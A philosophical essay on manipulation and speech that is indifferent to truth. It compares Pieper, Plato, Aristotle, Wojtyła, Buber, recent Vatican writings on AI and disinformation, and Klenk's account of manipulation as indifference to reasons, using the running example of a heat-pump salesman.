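Pieper thinks flattery spreads because it works. As the rewards grow, more people take it up, until it threatens the whole community, which can't function without words, and not just the press or television. Public speech then loses its connection to truth. Mars Hill Audio's *The Corruption of the Word and the Displacement of Reality* reprints extracts in which Pieper says that such speech is available for "any ruler" to use. He doesn't explain why, but he presumably means that people who no longer ask whether a slogan is true have lost their usual reason for rejecting the next one.

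When the powerful use flattery, it becomes propaganda, which Pieper says always contains a threat. The best propaganda hides the threat well but leaves it recognisable, so that people who give in can believe they are being reasonable, or even doing what they wanted to do anyway. For example, a party newspaper might congratulate a street on its near-perfect attendance at Sunday's rally. The article makes no explicit threat, but the one family that stayed at home would recognise the implied one. In the terms used earlier, the article is both manipulation and coercion.

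At the last stage, people live in what Pieper calls a fictitious reality. They may know a thousand details and still miss what matters, and they no longer look for the truth because they are satisfied with what they have. Pieper, who had lived in Nazi Germany, feared this would happen to whole populations, as Frankfurt feared it would happen to bullshitters. Kelly, in *Joining the Dots between Language and Power*, quotes Pieper tracing the violence of tyrannies, including torture and the concentration camps, back to an "almost imperceptible moment when the word loses its dignity".

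### A definition or a forecast?

In a sentence quoted in Classical Ed Review, Pieper says that language cut off from truth "invariably turns into an instrument of power" and that it has been one "by its very nature, right from the start". Taken literally, these claims conflict, because nothing can turn into what it already was. This leaves it unclear whether he is saying what truth-indifferent speech is or what it leads to.

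They do fit if "power" covers two things. The first is the small power the seller has over one homeowner as soon as he gets her to sign without letting her see whether she should. The second is a ruler's power over a public that has stopped asking questions, and whether sales patter leads to that is a question for historians.

The conceptual claim is convincing about speakers who knowingly set truth aside to get something from a listener who trusts them, but it isn't true of everyone who is indifferent to truth. Pieper's fourth step assumes that a speaker who isn't sharing reality must be trying to influence the listener, and some speakers do neither. Fania Pascal, as far as we know, wasn't trying to get anything from Wittgenstein, and the server at the potluck just wasn't listening.

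The forecast has less support. Nazi Germany shows that corrupt speech and tyranny can go together, but not which came first, and rulers who already have power can do a great deal to corrupt speech. A story Pieper tells in *The Condition of Philosophy Today* illustrates this. Students from beyond the Iron Curtain told a discussion group in Berlin that their countries could not publish a certain Russian novel because it allegedly distorted the truth about the Revolution. The others replied that people could perhaps find out the truth if they had somewhere to discuss it free of official instructions. Pieper concluded that such a "free room" needs political protection from outside as well as a will to truth among the people in it. In this story the state restricted speech and claimed to be defending the truth.

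"Invariably" is surely too strong. Many countries have had decades of misleading advertising without falling to a tyrant. Elsewhere Pieper writes more cautiously of "proneness and vulnerability", which is believable but hard to test, because a society can be vulnerable for a long time without anything going wrong.

### Novels, jokes, weddings and the weather

Much harmless speech is neither true nor meant to be, but Plato judged some of it harshly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato on Rhetoric and Poetry*, Socrates treats tragedy in the *Gorgias* as a kind of rhetoric because, without its rhythm and metre, it is a speech to please a crowd.

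Pieper could give a gentler answer. In *The Condition of Philosophy Today* he defines truth as "reality's coming to man's sight", and he groups the poet with the philosopher, as people who don't fit into the everyday world of getting things done. By that definition a novel can show its readers what grief is like even though the widow in it never existed. The Personalist Project's *The master/slave dynamic in writing* gives a harder case, a real playwright whose declared goal is to manipulate his audience into a particular emotion. If he wants tears and doesn't care whether anybody grieves the way his characters do, he is quite like the indifferent seller. But unlike the homeowner, who did not invite the seller in to be fooled about her bill, his audience came to the theatre to be moved.

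Jokes are an easier case. Lorkovic points out that a lie works only because words are supposed to communicate reality. Nobody expects the joke about the horse in the bar to do that, so the teller and his audience remain partners.

Ritual and small talk are stronger counterexamples to the argument. A registrar who pronounces a couple married creates the marriage rather than reporting it. When two neighbours standing in the snow agree that it is "cold again", neither makes anything known to the other, but they are treating each other as people, which is arguably the whole purpose of the exchange. So the bond between speakers can survive even when they are not using speech to describe reality.

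Pieper might answer that goodwill is real too, and that a remark about the weather makes it known. He could add that a neighbour who fakes goodwill to borrow a ladder is exactly what he means by a flatterer. This reply accounts for small talk, but it stretches "making reality known" until it covers almost any friendly remark. He would do better to limit the argument to statements that a listener will take as information. That narrower argument would still give him everything he needs against the sophists, though it would no longer be a theory of all language.

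### Was Plato fair to the sophists?

Plato is a hostile source on the sophists. Lorkovic admits that some of the dialogues make them look silly, perhaps ungenerously, though Plato treats Gorgias and Protagoras more seriously. Even in the *Gorgias*, Socrates says he can't tell whether the rhetoric he calls flattery is the kind Gorgias practises. The Stanford Encyclopedia adds that Plato never makes clear how a sophist differs from a rhetorician, and that Socrates himself drifts into long speeches and ends the dialogue with a myth.

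The Gorgias of the dialogue also seems to care about more than winning. He says that speakers should use rhetoric fairly, just as a boxer should not use his skill to hit his parents and friends. If a pupil misuses rhetoric, he says, people should blame the pupil, not the teacher. Socrates catches him in a contradiction only because Gorgias also agrees to teach justice to any pupil who lacks it, and a just pupil would never misuse rhetoric. Polus protests that Gorgias agreed to this out of shame.

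The real Gorgias argued that nothing exists, that if anything did exist we could not know it, and that if we could know it we could not communicate it. Lorkovic attributes this outlook to sophists in general, in effect calling them all nihilists, but one surviving thesis by one sophist is weak evidence about the rest.

Prudentia Politica's *Abuse of Language, Abuse of Power* (2013) reports that Pieper mentions the philosopher Hegel, who called the sophists "extremely refined and learned people", and the classicist Werner Jaeger, who saw them as the earliest humanists. Pieper thinks their refinement made them more dangerous. He is criticizing a temptation he finds in every age, so his argument could survive the discovery that Gorgias was conscientious. He could then no longer use the historical sophists as evidence of where indifference to truth leads, but his point about the seller and the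 homeowner would still hold.

### Aristotle's defence of rhetoric

Aristotle, in *Rhetoric*, gives a better defence of rhetoric than Gorgias did. He defines it as the ability to see the available means of persuasion in any case, and gives four reasons for learning it. First, true and just causes naturally tend to win, so when they lose, their speakers are to blame. Second, some audiences can't follow instruction even from someone with exact knowledge, so a speaker has to start from ideas everybody shares. Third, being able to argue both sides helps us see the facts and answer people who argue unfairly, though we must not make anyone believe what is wrong. Fourth, it would be odd to be ashamed of being unable to defend yourself with your fists but not of being unable to defend yourself with words.

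Aristotle answers the objection that a clever speaker can do great harm by replying that health, wealth, military skill and every other good thing except virtue can do so too. He avoids the contradiction that trapped Gorgias because he doesn't claim that learning rhetoric makes anyone just. He thinks a sophist differs from other skilled arguers in purpose, not ability.

Pieper can accept nearly all of this. He too finds the fault in the speaker's purpose, and he doesn't object to good prose. The honest advocate may open with the bill and describe the pump as a fridge running backwards, because this helps the homeowner see how things are. Aristotle shares some of Pieper's disgust. He says that working a judge up to anger, envy or pity is like warping a carpenter's rule before using it, although he later counts stirring the audience's emotions among the means of persuasion.

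Aristotle and Pieper differ over how much being true helps a claim persuade. Aristotle thinks that what is true is "practically always easier to prove and easier to believe in". If so, a speaker who cared only about persuading people would usually tell them the truth, and his indifference to it would do little harm. Pieper stresses that something can be brilliantly written or staged and still be entirely false.

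Aristotle gives a reason to expect that both are right in different settings. People in a political assembly are deciding about their own vital interests, so they are on their guard and speakers gain less by straying from the point. Jurors are deciding other people's affairs, and they tend to give in to whichever speaker pleases them. Like an assembly member, the homeowner has a personal stake in the decision, because the money is hers. But she can't check the seller's figure, so her interest in the truth gives him no reason to tell it.

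## The personalist case that such speech uses the listener

Pieper holds that a speaker who gives up on truth turns the listener into an object, but he says little about why this wrongs her. Personalists explain this more fully. Personalism is a family of philosophies that start ethics from the person and hold that nobody may merely use a person. In an article on the ethics of mass media, Modrzejewski (2016) writes that a personalist judges an act by whether it serves the good of persons, and condemns it if it violates someone's life, dignity or freedom.

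Karol Wojtyła (1920–2005), who taught ethics at the Catholic University of Lublin and became Pope John Paul II in 1978, developed the version of the personalist case that is most useful here. His *Love and Responsibility* (1960) is mainly about sexual ethics, but he begins by asking when one person may use another, a question that applies just as well to a sales visit.

### Wojtyła's norm and Kant's formula

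In Wojtyła's sense, to use something is to employ it as a means to your own end. We do this with things all the time, but a person is different because she is "somebody" and not "something", meaning that she can think and choose her own ends. Yet people constantly serve each other's ends. An employer needs workers to fill his orders, an officer sends soldiers towards an objective they may not know, and parents bring up children for purposes the children don't yet understand. If all of this were wrong, people could hardly live together.

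Immanuel Kant dealt with this difficulty in 1785 by using the word "merely". Under his formula of humanity, we must always treat humanity, in ourselves and in everyone else, also as an end and never merely as a means. By "humanity" he meant roughly the capacity to set ends for ourselves by reason. In Wojtyła's version, whenever your action concerns a person, you may not treat him merely as a means, but must reckon with the fact that "the person himself has or at least should have his end".

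The new wording emphasizes what this particular person is trying to do. The homeowner wants a warm house that she can afford to heat, and anyone selling her a heat pump has to take that into account. Wojtyła includes the phrase "or at least should have" because he thinks people can choose bad ends, so respecting someone doesn't mean going along with whatever she wants.

From this he draws the personalist norm. Its negative half is that a person is a kind of good that nobody may treat as an object of use. Its positive half, in the wording of the encyclopedia entry *Personalist Ethics*, is that towards a person "the only proper and adequate attitude is love".

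Love here is mainly a shared choice of a good end, rather than a feeling. Wojtyła applies the word even to an officer and a soldier, and adds that he doesn't mean affection. Both want to defend their country, and because both have chosen that end, the soldier is not just the officer's tool. But this is true only if the other person recognises the end as good and makes it his own.

By this standard the honest advocate doesn't merely use the homeowner, although she needs the homeowner's signature to make the sale. Both want a heating system that will cut the bill, and the advocate would give up the sale if the pump couldn't do that. The book's Polish editors explain in a note that a person may serve someone else's purpose, even unknowingly, as long as the purpose is honourable and the other would put her value as a person ahead of it if the two conflicted. So the indifferent seller is at fault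 because he would always put his purpose ahead of the homeowner, not because he has a purpose or even because he leaves her unaware of part of it.

### Governing oneself through truth

The norm explains what it is to use a person, but not what truth has to do with it. Karol Wojtyła relied on a theory of freedom to explain that connection, and his fellow Lublin philosopher Tadeusz Styczeń developed the theory further. *Man Is Himself Through Truth* (Wojciech Wojtyła, 2022) reconstructs the theory and takes its title from a remark that Karol Wojtyła, the future pope, made as a cardinal.

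On this theory, acting freely means governing oneself, which takes more than not being forced. Nobody forces a hungry animal to take food, but the animal doesn't govern itself. A person can stand back from her impulses, and from what other people want of her, by asking what is true and especially what is truly good. She governs herself when she acts on her answer. Her freedom therefore depends on truth, because without it the strongest impulse or pressure would decide what she does. Nobody else can do this for her. In *Love and Responsibility*, Wojtyła observes that someone may want very much for me to want what he wants, and that I can still not want it.

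Styczeń illustrates the theory with a Polish John Smith, one of the many people imprisoned under martial law in the 1980s for "anti-state" activity. The authorities tell him that he can go free if he signs a statement, but signing would mean denying something he knows to be true. Styczeń thinks that Smith would be deserting himself if he signed, and that he keeps his freedom by staying in his cell, as Socrates did when he refused the escape his friends had arranged.

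Smith is facing coercion, not manipulation, and unlike the homeowner, he has the advantage of knowing the truth he is refusing to betray. Nobody asks the homeowner to deny anything she knows. She acts on what she takes to be true, which Styczeń admires, and the seller is counting on her to do so.

Together, the norm and the theory of freedom give an argument against the seller:

1. A person governs herself by acting on what she has grasped as true and good.
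2. A speaker who wants to move her, and who picks his words without regard for truth, isn't trying to give her anything to grasp. He gives her whatever will produce the decision he wants.
3. If he succeeds, she uses her power of self-government to carry out his decision.
4. Putting that power to work for an end she has had no real chance to judge is using her merely as a means.
5. This is so even if the end is good for her, since she still hasn't recognised it and made it her own.

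The last step rules out benevolent manipulation, which is manipulating someone for their own good. Wojtyła supports it by writing that not even God may use a person as a means. If God wants to direct people towards some end, he first lets them know what it is, so that they can choose it for themselves, and he doesn't save anyone against their will. If a being who can't be wrong about what is good for us has to go through our understanding, then so does a salesman who is right about which boiler we need. The Polish editors add that wanting the best for someone doesn't guarantee that you are treating her with love. You may misjudge what a person is and end up using her in the name of love, which they think is more dangerous because you won't notice.

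The weakest point in the argument is the word "grasped". The homeowner probably can't follow the advocate's calculation either, so she takes the figure on trust. Nobody can check everything, and if people govern themselves only when they have worked everything out, the advocate bypasses the homeowner's judgment too, and so does every doctor. Personalists sometimes lean towards this demanding view. Modrzejewski says that people find it easier to accept truths "prepared before", often by the mass media, and that in Wojtyła's opinion their dignity obliges them to make the effort to search for themselves.

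A more reasonable requirement is that she understand what kind of source she is relying on. The homeowner may believe that a competent person has looked into her bill and would have told her if the answer had been different. That belief is true of the advocate but false of the indifferent seller, who wants her to keep it. If the advocate has honestly misread a tariff, the homeowner acts on a falsehood, but nobody has used her, because she was still right about the kind of source she was relying on.

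### Buber's propagandist and educator

The Jewish philosopher Martin Buber (1878–1965) reached a similar conclusion without this theory of freedom. He is best known for *I and Thou* (1923). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Martin Buber* explains that the book distinguishes two ways of relating to others. In an I-It relation, a subject deals with an object of thought or action, while in an I-Thou relation, one subject meets another.

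"Elements of the Interhuman", an essay in Buber's *The Knowledge of Man*, is about what can go wrong when people meet. Buber distinguishes people who live mostly from what they are from those who live mostly from what they wish to seem, though nearly everyone does some of both. The first sort simply looks at the person in front of him, while the second "makes" his look so that it will seem spontaneous and suggest an interesting inner life. Buber imagines a conversation between Peter and Paul, two men of the second sort. Besides the two living men, six ghosts are in the room: each man as he wants to appear to the other, as he does appear to the other, and as he appears to himself. Buber asks what room is left for real contact.

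Buber writes that, whatever truth means elsewhere, between people it means that they "communicate themselves to one another as what they are". This is a different demand from accuracy, because a speaker could state every fact correctly while faking his interest in the listener. The indifferent seller could meet much of this demand by admitting that he hasn't done the sums on the heating bill and says "a third" because it works, though he would then probably lose the sale.

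Later in the essay Buber contrasts two ways of influencing how people think and live. The propagandist tries to impose his opinion on someone so that the other person takes it for his own insight. He studies people's individual qualities only to exploit them. The educator believes that what is right is already present in the pupil as a possibility, in a form particular to that pupil, and tries to help it unfold. According to *Education*, a chapter on Buber's views, the teacher he describes presents values by "a lifted finger or subtle hint" rather than imposing them.

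Speakers can have the fault Buber finds in the propagandist even if they care about the truth. A party worker who is certain that his party is right can impose that conviction on people as ruthlessly as a cynic could. Buber suspects that such a man doesn't fully believe in his cause, since he won't trust it to win people over without special methods. This suspicion is shrewd but not always fair. A health official who frightens people into getting vaccinated may have complete faith in the vaccine but doubt that the public has the patience to hear the case for it.

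He comes closer to describing indifference to truth in a passage quoted in *The Life of Dialogue*, a study of his thought. If a speaker thinks more about the effect he is having than about what he has to say, he "inevitably works as a destroyer", because what he says enters the conversation already deformed. Unlike Pieper's remarks on flattery, the passage allows for mixed motives. The advocate also thinks about her effect on the homeowner, but she thinks more about the bill.

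Like the propagandist, the educator wants to have an effect and has his own idea of what is right. One difference is how each would respond to a listener who understood perfectly well and still said no. The educator might be disappointed but would have to accept that this person had unfolded differently, while the propagandist would try another technique.

### What the Vatican has written about AI

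The Holy See has applied similar ideas to artificial intelligence in two recent documents. *Antiqua et Nova* (2025) compares AI with human intelligence, which it describes as "God's gift fashioned for the assimilation of truth". In its account, people naturally want to know why things are as they are, and they exercise their intelligence together, in dialogue. The Vatican therefore worries that AI, which can produce text and images that nobody can tell from human work, may add to a "growing crisis of truth in the public forum". This extends the first step of the argument against the seller to a whole society. If people live by what they take to be true, anything that makes truth harder to find affects how well they can govern themselves.

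Leo XIV goes further in paragraphs 132 to 137 of *Magnifica Humanitas* (May 2026), his encyclical on AI. He says AI amplifies disinformation but did not start it. He doesn't want a central authority or an automated system to decide what is true, because people establish facts by checking sources, arguing responsibly and trusting one another. He warns that those who control great technological and economic resources can influence what huge numbers of people believe about the world, the family and even God. He calls this "pure power detached from truth", which openly or subtly imposes whatever its holders want people to accept. This is very close to Buber's account of the propagandist, but on a far larger scale.

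Leo makes his strongest claim in paragraph 134: "Indifference to the truth leads, slowly but surely, to a descent into totalitarianism." He supports it with Hannah Arendt's remark that the ideal subjects of totalitarian rule are not convinced believers but people who no longer distinguish fact from fiction or true from false. His claim is about politics and doesn't define manipulation. It also mainly concerns a public that has lost interest in what is true and is content with what seems useful, whereas the seller is a speaker who is indifferent to truth. Salesmen could be manipulative even if their customers still cared very much about the truth.

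As a political claim it has the same weakness as Pieper's forecast. Arendt describes the people who suit a totalitarian regime, but it doesn't follow that such people bring one about. Totalitarian rulers also don't usually present themselves as indifferent to truth. Modrzejewski writes of the "total truth" of such systems, a partial view that they promote as absolute. In the 1991 encyclical *Centesimus Annus*, as Wojciech Wojtyła reports it, John Paul II argued that if people recognise no truth above them, no principle can guarantee just relations between them, and force takes over. This suggests how indifference to truth might lead to totalitarian rule, since people without power need a standard to appeal to against those who have it, but it doesn't justify the word "surely".

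In paragraph 137 Leo concludes that truth belongs to everyone in common, so powerful people have no special claim to it. He wants an "ecology of communication", including more transparency about how platforms select content, protection of personal data, serious journalism and better education in using AI. Catholic Moral Theology's *The Encyclical* compares truth to the earth and its resources, which people have to look after together. It also describes how the critic Neil Postman used to trick colleagues by telling them about a supposed study showing that chocolate eclairs help people lose weight. If he acted well, about two-thirds of them didn't disbelieve him. Postman thought they lacked a coherent picture of the world that would have shown them the story was absurd. If he was right, making chatbots more accurate would solve only part of the problem.

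Leo doesn't derive this from the personalist norm step by step. He invokes the norm more plainly when he discusses jobs, writing that "the human person is an end, not a means". His paragraphs on truth are mostly about what a society needs. The older personalist writings are more helpful for understanding what one speaker does to one listener.

### Does the argument need God?

Readers who don't share the Vatican's faith may wonder how much of this they can accept. Hołub, Biesaga and colleagues (2019), in *Karol Wojtyła*, say that Wojtyła treated the truths of faith as the most important point of reference for his academic work, though they don't think theology set its direction. He also accepted Thomas Aquinas's view that the mind can reach a reality beyond the senses and grasp its essence, which many philosophers would deny.

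Styczeń seems to have felt the difficulty. Wojciech Wojtyła reports him as saying that even if Christianity turned out to be a sheer myth, nobody could deny its power to stir people over human dignity. That may be true, but Christianity's influence doesn't show that dignity can do without a religious foundation.

The argument against the heat pump seller requires fewer assumptions than Wojtyła believed. It requires only that people can understand reasons and choose ends, that they usually do both better when they know the relevant facts, and that it is wrong to treat them merely as tools. An atheist can accept all three. The example of God's restraint will persuade only believers, but others can reach the same conclusion by asking whether they would mind learning that a well-meaning friend had been steering them for years.

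The secular version lacks the idea that every human being has dignity by nature, so it is harder to explain what is wrong with using someone who can't yet reason or no longer can. A secular philosopher who falls back on Kant may have another problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Kant's idea of rational agency seems extremely intellectual, so that respecting people might mean never appealing to their emotions. Wojtyła's norm doesn't have this consequence, because an appeal to feeling can help someone recognise a good. For example, if the advocate asks the homeowner to remember how cold the back bedroom was last January, the advocate is reminding her of a reason.

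### Kindly tact

A more everyday worry is that the argument forbids ordinary kindness. Most of us choose our words with other people's feelings in mind, and sometimes say things that aren't quite true.

Much of this is harmless on any personalist view. For Buber, you can be truthful with someone without saying everything that comes into your head. Modrzejewski reports that John Paul II advised patience in dialogue and wanted people to reveal the truth "with respect for the intelligence and consciences of others". On this view, a doctor may wait until a patient's daughter has arrived before giving him bad news, and a teacher may start with what is good about an essay, because both still intend to tell the truth.

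White lies are a harder case for this argument. Suppose a man about to give a wedding speech asks a friend whether his hands are shaking. They are, but she says "not at all" because she thinks this will calm him down. He takes her answer as information, though she chose it purely for its effect. The whole argument seems to apply, yet it sounds absurd to say that she used him as a tool.

She might reply that they share an end, since they both want the speech to go well. That makes her very different from the seller, and it is surely why most people would forgive her at once. But he asked a question, and she managed him instead of answering it. If she had said "a bit, but nobody will see them from the tables", she would have been just as kind and he would have known the truth. Personalists can object to the lie without treating it as a serious wrong.

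For the same reason, they should be careful about calling such acts wrong overall. The two halves of Wojtyła's norm, love and respect, can conflict. A person who loves someone frightened wants to comfort him, but respecting his judgment means not saying comforting things regardless of whether they are true. It is usually possible to do both, though perhaps not when a dying man asks whether his estranged son has telephoned. In such cases, the norm doesn't determine which half should give way.

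### Harm and autonomy as simpler explanations

The seller may do wrong for a reason unrelated to using people, most obviously harm, since a heat pump in the wrong house can cost its owner a lot of money. But harm can't fully explain why manipulation is wrong, because manipulation sometimes benefits its target and still seems objectionable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds few if any defenders of the view that manipulation is wrong only when, and because, it does harm.

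Lost autonomy is a better candidate, because manipulation influences people's decisions in ways that don't seem to leave them in charge. But some cases are awkward for this account too. A teacher might manipulate a student into taking a course that leaves her with more career options and a more critical mind. Or suppose Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner, is now tempted to go back, and sticks to her decision only because her friend Irving manipulates her. Most people would probably say that Irving did the right thing, but that it would have been better if he could have found another way. Defenders of the autonomy account can explain this by saying that he reduced her autonomy briefly to protect it in the long run.

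Sarah Buss makes a more basic objection. She argues that a manipulator usually doesn't take away his target's choice, and relies on the target to make one. She also argues that an autonomous person wouldn't always refuse to be manipulated, since people who are falling in love often manipulate each other and may be glad of it.

Personalists can answer the point about choice with Wojtyła's theory, which holds that people govern themselves only if they can choose in the light of the truth. The homeowner chooses the heat pump, but she isn't governing herself when she does. A critic could fairly object that this is largely an autonomy account with a richer idea of autonomy.

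The two accounts differ in how they explain what is wrong with failed manipulation. Suppose the homeowner sends the seller away because she dislikes him. She has lost no money and has kept full control of her decision. An appeal to harm and lost autonomy can explain only why he was wrong to risk causing them, whereas a personalist can say that he had already treated her as a tool.

Massimo Renzo, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, defends a secular version of this idea. He argues that a manipulator leaves his target's ability to respond to reasons intact and exploits it for his own ends. This describes the homeowner's situation well. Renzo thinks it covers benevolent manipulation too, because someone who manipulates you into achieving your own goal is still imposing an end on you, namely that you achieve it. This seems strained in Tonya's case, since she had set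 herself that goal before Irving did anything. It would be more convincing to fault Irving's method. He could have reminded her why she left, but instead he got her to stay away without giving her the chance to see that reason again.

Sophie Gibert doubts that manipulation involves any special wrong. On her view, it is wrong only when it infringes some independent right. Her account fits the seller's case well, since a customer plausibly has a right to honest information about what she is buying, but it fits less well when a mother sighs on the phone until her son agrees to spend Christmas with her, because it isn't clear which of his rights she has infringed.

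These explanations need not exclude one another. Harm probably explains most of why selling someone a bad heat pump is more serious than giving them a false compliment. The idea of using someone is most helpful when the target has not been harmed but still seems to have grounds for complaint.

### Is manipulation usually harmless?

In a 2025 book, Shlomo Cohen argues that manipulation is "not even typically bad" and only seems so because people think of the most extreme examples. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his evidence is that people in ordinary social life use non-rational means to calm each other's insecurities, smooth over awkward moments and prevent misunderstandings. Cohen counts much of this as manipulation, on a deliberately loose definition, and he thinks human relations depend on it so heavily that manipulation can't be bad at its core.

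He is right that these influences are everywhere and that life would be worse without them. A personalist could answer that many of them don't use anybody. Suppose a host notices that a guest is shy, seats her beside someone easy to talk to and laughs a little more than usual at her first joke. The host is influencing her by something other than argument, but the guest would probably be touched if she found out. She came hoping to enjoy herself, and the host wants that for her too, so they share the kind of common end Wojtyła had in mind.

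Now suppose that the host does the same things because he wants the guest to invest in his restaurant. She would have good reason to feel used, even though the evening went just as smoothly. Cohen could accept this and say that only the second host did anything wrong. He and the personalist would then disagree mostly about whether to call the first host manipulative. Even if we use the word as broadly as Cohen does, we still have to explain what the second host did wrong.

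## Klenk's account of manipulation as indifference to reasons

For Klenk, whether an influence is manipulative depends on why someone chose it over another way of influencing the person. The host who wants an investor is manipulating his guest, because he laughs at her joke to make her friendlier and would have laughed whether or not she learned anything about his restaurant from it. The kind host is harder to classify. He gives his guest a good reason to relax if he laughs to show her that she is welcome, but if he laughs only because laughter relaxes people, he is manipulating her too, however much she enjoys the evening.

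### The definition

In *(Online) Manipulation*, Klenk says that a person M aims to manipulate another person S if and only if both of these hold:

- M aims to get S to do, think or feel something by some method;
- M disregards whether that method reveals to S any reasons S may have for doing, thinking or feeling it.

M disregards whether the method shows S her reasons, though he may still care whether she has any. Suppose a seller knows that a homeowner's house is ideal for a heat pump. He has noticed that people sign sooner if he sighs about their grandchildren, so he does this. He may be pleased that she has good reasons to buy, but he doesn't care whether sighing shows them to her, so he is manipulating her. This is true even if she notices, since Klenk holds that people can manipulate each other openly.

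This standard requires less of a seller than Wojtyła's norm does. In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk rejects the idea that manipulators are people who don't care whether the change they want is reasonable for the other person. On that view, only altruists and people with shared goals could avoid manipulating anyone. A marketer who puts up a poster about the actual benefits of a new medicine needn't care about the lives of everyone who walks past it. By the same reasoning, the honest advocate may have no interest in the homeowner's welfare, provided she goes through the sum with the homeowner in order to show her why the pump is worth buying.

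The definition covers acting manipulatively, which a person can do without succeeding. *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* (Klenk, 2022) gives a separate account of being manipulated, on which a person's behaviour is manipulated if an injustice explains it in the right way. Klenk's example is Othello, whom Iago tricks into believing that Desdemona has been unfaithful. Even if she had been, Othello could complain about how he came to believe it. The two accounts can differ about a single conversation. If a homeowner sees through the sighing and shows the seller out, the seller has acted manipulatively without manipulating her into anything.

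### From carelessness to indifference

Klenk has changed both the name and the wording of his view. He first called manipulation "careless" influence, and for a while "negligent" influence. Klenk explains that "careless" made readers think of lazy people, when many manipulators plan with great care. "Indifferent" better describes Iago, who plans everything and cares whether Othello sees any reasons only insofar as seeing them will make Othello do what he wants.

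The change in wording matters more. In *Algorithmic transparency and manipulation*, Klenk (2023) defines manipulation as purposeful influence where the choice of method "is not explained by the aim to reveal reasons". Only something with a mind can disregard anything, and philosophers disagree about whether companies or machines have intentions. But we can often explain what a company or a machine does by its function, so the new wording can apply to them whether or not they have intentions.

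The new wording also deals better with liars, although Klenk doesn't give this as a motive. The man who falsely tells the owner of a draughty house that her bill will fall is making sure that his words don't show her what reasons she has, so "disregards" is an odd word for what he does. The new wording fits him because the aim of revealing reasons doesn't explain what he says.

The original definition also differs in mentioning only reasons *for* what the manipulator wants. A seller might work hard to show the homeowner every reason for buying the pump, and just as hard to hide that the outdoor unit will hum beneath her bedroom window. Read literally, that definition implies he isn't manipulating her, which can't be right. In *Liberty, Manipulation, and Algorithmic Transparency*, Klenk (2024) instead says that people should aim to reveal to each other the reasons for and against. This version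 counts the seller as manipulative, along with McKenna's historian, who states only the facts that favour his cause.

### Indifference to truth without indifference to reasons

A speaker can be indifferent to truth, to reasons, to both or to neither. The table gives one heat-pump seller for each combination.

| | Chooses the method to show her reasons | Chooses the method for something else |
|---|---|---|
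| What he or she says depends on whether it is true | The advocate works out the bill for this house and takes the homeowner through the sum. | A seller checks that a boiler of her make once poisoned a family, and tells her because frightened people sign. He knows that hers passed its safety test last week. |
| What he or she says doesn't depend on whether it is true | A seller has worked out the bill and explains it with a story about a Mrs Hughes, whose house is just like this one. He has no idea whether Mrs Hughes exists. | A seller says "by a third" because it closes sales, and has never looked into it. |

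Under Klenk's definition, the two sellers on the right are manipulators and the two on the left are not. The liar belongs with the man who frightens people because both pay close attention to the facts.

The story about Mrs Hughes is the hardest case to defend as non-manipulative. If the homeowner takes Mrs Hughes for a real customer whose savings prove that heat pumps work, the seller has given the homeowner evidence that may not exist, and we can no longer say that he told the story to show her what reasons she has. He avoids manipulating the homeowner only if Mrs Hughes serves as an illustration, as a diagram would. So a speaker who is indifferent to the truth of a claim is also indifferent to reasons when the claim itself is supposed to be the listener's reason, as "by a third" is. If the words only help the listener see a reason she already has, the speaker can be indifferent to their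 truth without manipulating her.

Klenk compares manipulation to bullshit rather than to lying. A manipulator chooses how to influence people without regard to reasons, much as a bullshitter chooses what to say without regard to truth. His example is people who share fake news to show which group they belong to, with no interest in communicating the truth. It isn't clear that these people are manipulating anyone, though, because that depends on what they want their friends to think. Someone who wants his friends to believe the story has chosen it without regard to their reasons for believing it. But someone who only wants them to see that he is on their side has given them rather good evidence that he is. The student who wrote what his teacher wanted to read was in the same position.

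### The counterfactual test

We can't observe directly why someone chose a method, m, so Klenk suggests asking whether they would have chosen it even if it had revealed no reasons. A typical manipulator, he says, is thinking something like "I would have chosen m even if it did not reveal your reasons", though perhaps not consciously.

The advocate passes this test, because if the homeowner couldn't follow a column of figures, the advocate would have drawn her a picture. But the man with the poisoned family would have told the story anyway, and the seller would still have said "by a third".

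Klenk makes a slip when he applies the test to Headspace, a meditation app. He asks whether its designers would still have sent users "Mindful Moments" messages if the messages had revealed no reasons to be mindful. He writes that the messages are manipulative if the answer is "no". He must mean "yes", since designers who only wanted people to keep opening the app would have sent the messages anyway.

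Klenk attempts a more formal version in *Interpersonal Manipulation*. To avoid manipulating S, an influencer must satisfy two conditionals:

- if the method had not revealed reasons to S, the influencer would have chosen a different one;
- if the influencer had chosen the method, it would have revealed reasons to S.

He adds the latter because of Mr Spock, the strictly logical officer in *Star Trek*. Suppose you can influence Spock only by sending him written proofs, and proofs always reveal reasons to him. Your method could then never fail to reveal reasons, so you can't break the rule about choosing a different method. It would follow that nobody could manipulate Spock, and Klenk thinks that conclusion is false.

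The extra conditional doesn't seem to help, because any proof you send Spock does reveal reasons to him, so you satisfy it automatically. It also creates a new problem. If the homeowner doesn't understand the advocate's careful explanation, it hasn't revealed any reasons, so the advocate would count as a manipulator merely for explaining something badly. By 2023 Klenk had abandoned this result. He now prefers a narrow reading on which only the influencer's motives count. On this reading, a sincere attempt to reveal reasons isn't manipulative even if it fails, while an attempt to do something else is manipulative even if it happens to reveal some.

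### Gorin's politician

Moti Gorin's example of a politician raises the same difficulty as Spock in a more realistic setting. In Klenk's fullest version, the politician finds that voters care a great deal about the environment, gives them good arguments for protecting it and wins the election, though she doesn't care about the environment at all. When Klenk retells the story in *Rethinking Manipulation*, the politician doesn't care whether her arguments are true. He compares her to a political trickster who discovers that the voters are rational and fully informed. The trickster would switch to good arguments at once, but he would still care only about what works.

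By the counterfactual test, she is manipulative only if she would have used these arguments even if they had revealed no reasons. She wouldn't have, because these voters respond only to good arguments, and bad ones would have lost her the election. So she doesn't count as manipulative, which is the opposite of what Klenk wants. Whenever listeners respond only to reasons, anyone who wants to move them has to supply reasons, so the test doesn't distinguish honest speakers from cynical ones.

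The account can distinguish the politician from the advocate if we hold the effect fixed and ask whether each would have used arguments that revealed no reasons, had they worked just as well. The politician would have, but the advocate would not, if she is as honest as she seems. The test also gives a sensible answer about Spock, since we can ask whether you would have sent him a fallacious proof if you had thought he would fall for it. Klenk doesn't state the test this way, but in 2023 he suggests considering what an influencer would choose across a range of circumstances, which could include some where the voters are easier to fool.

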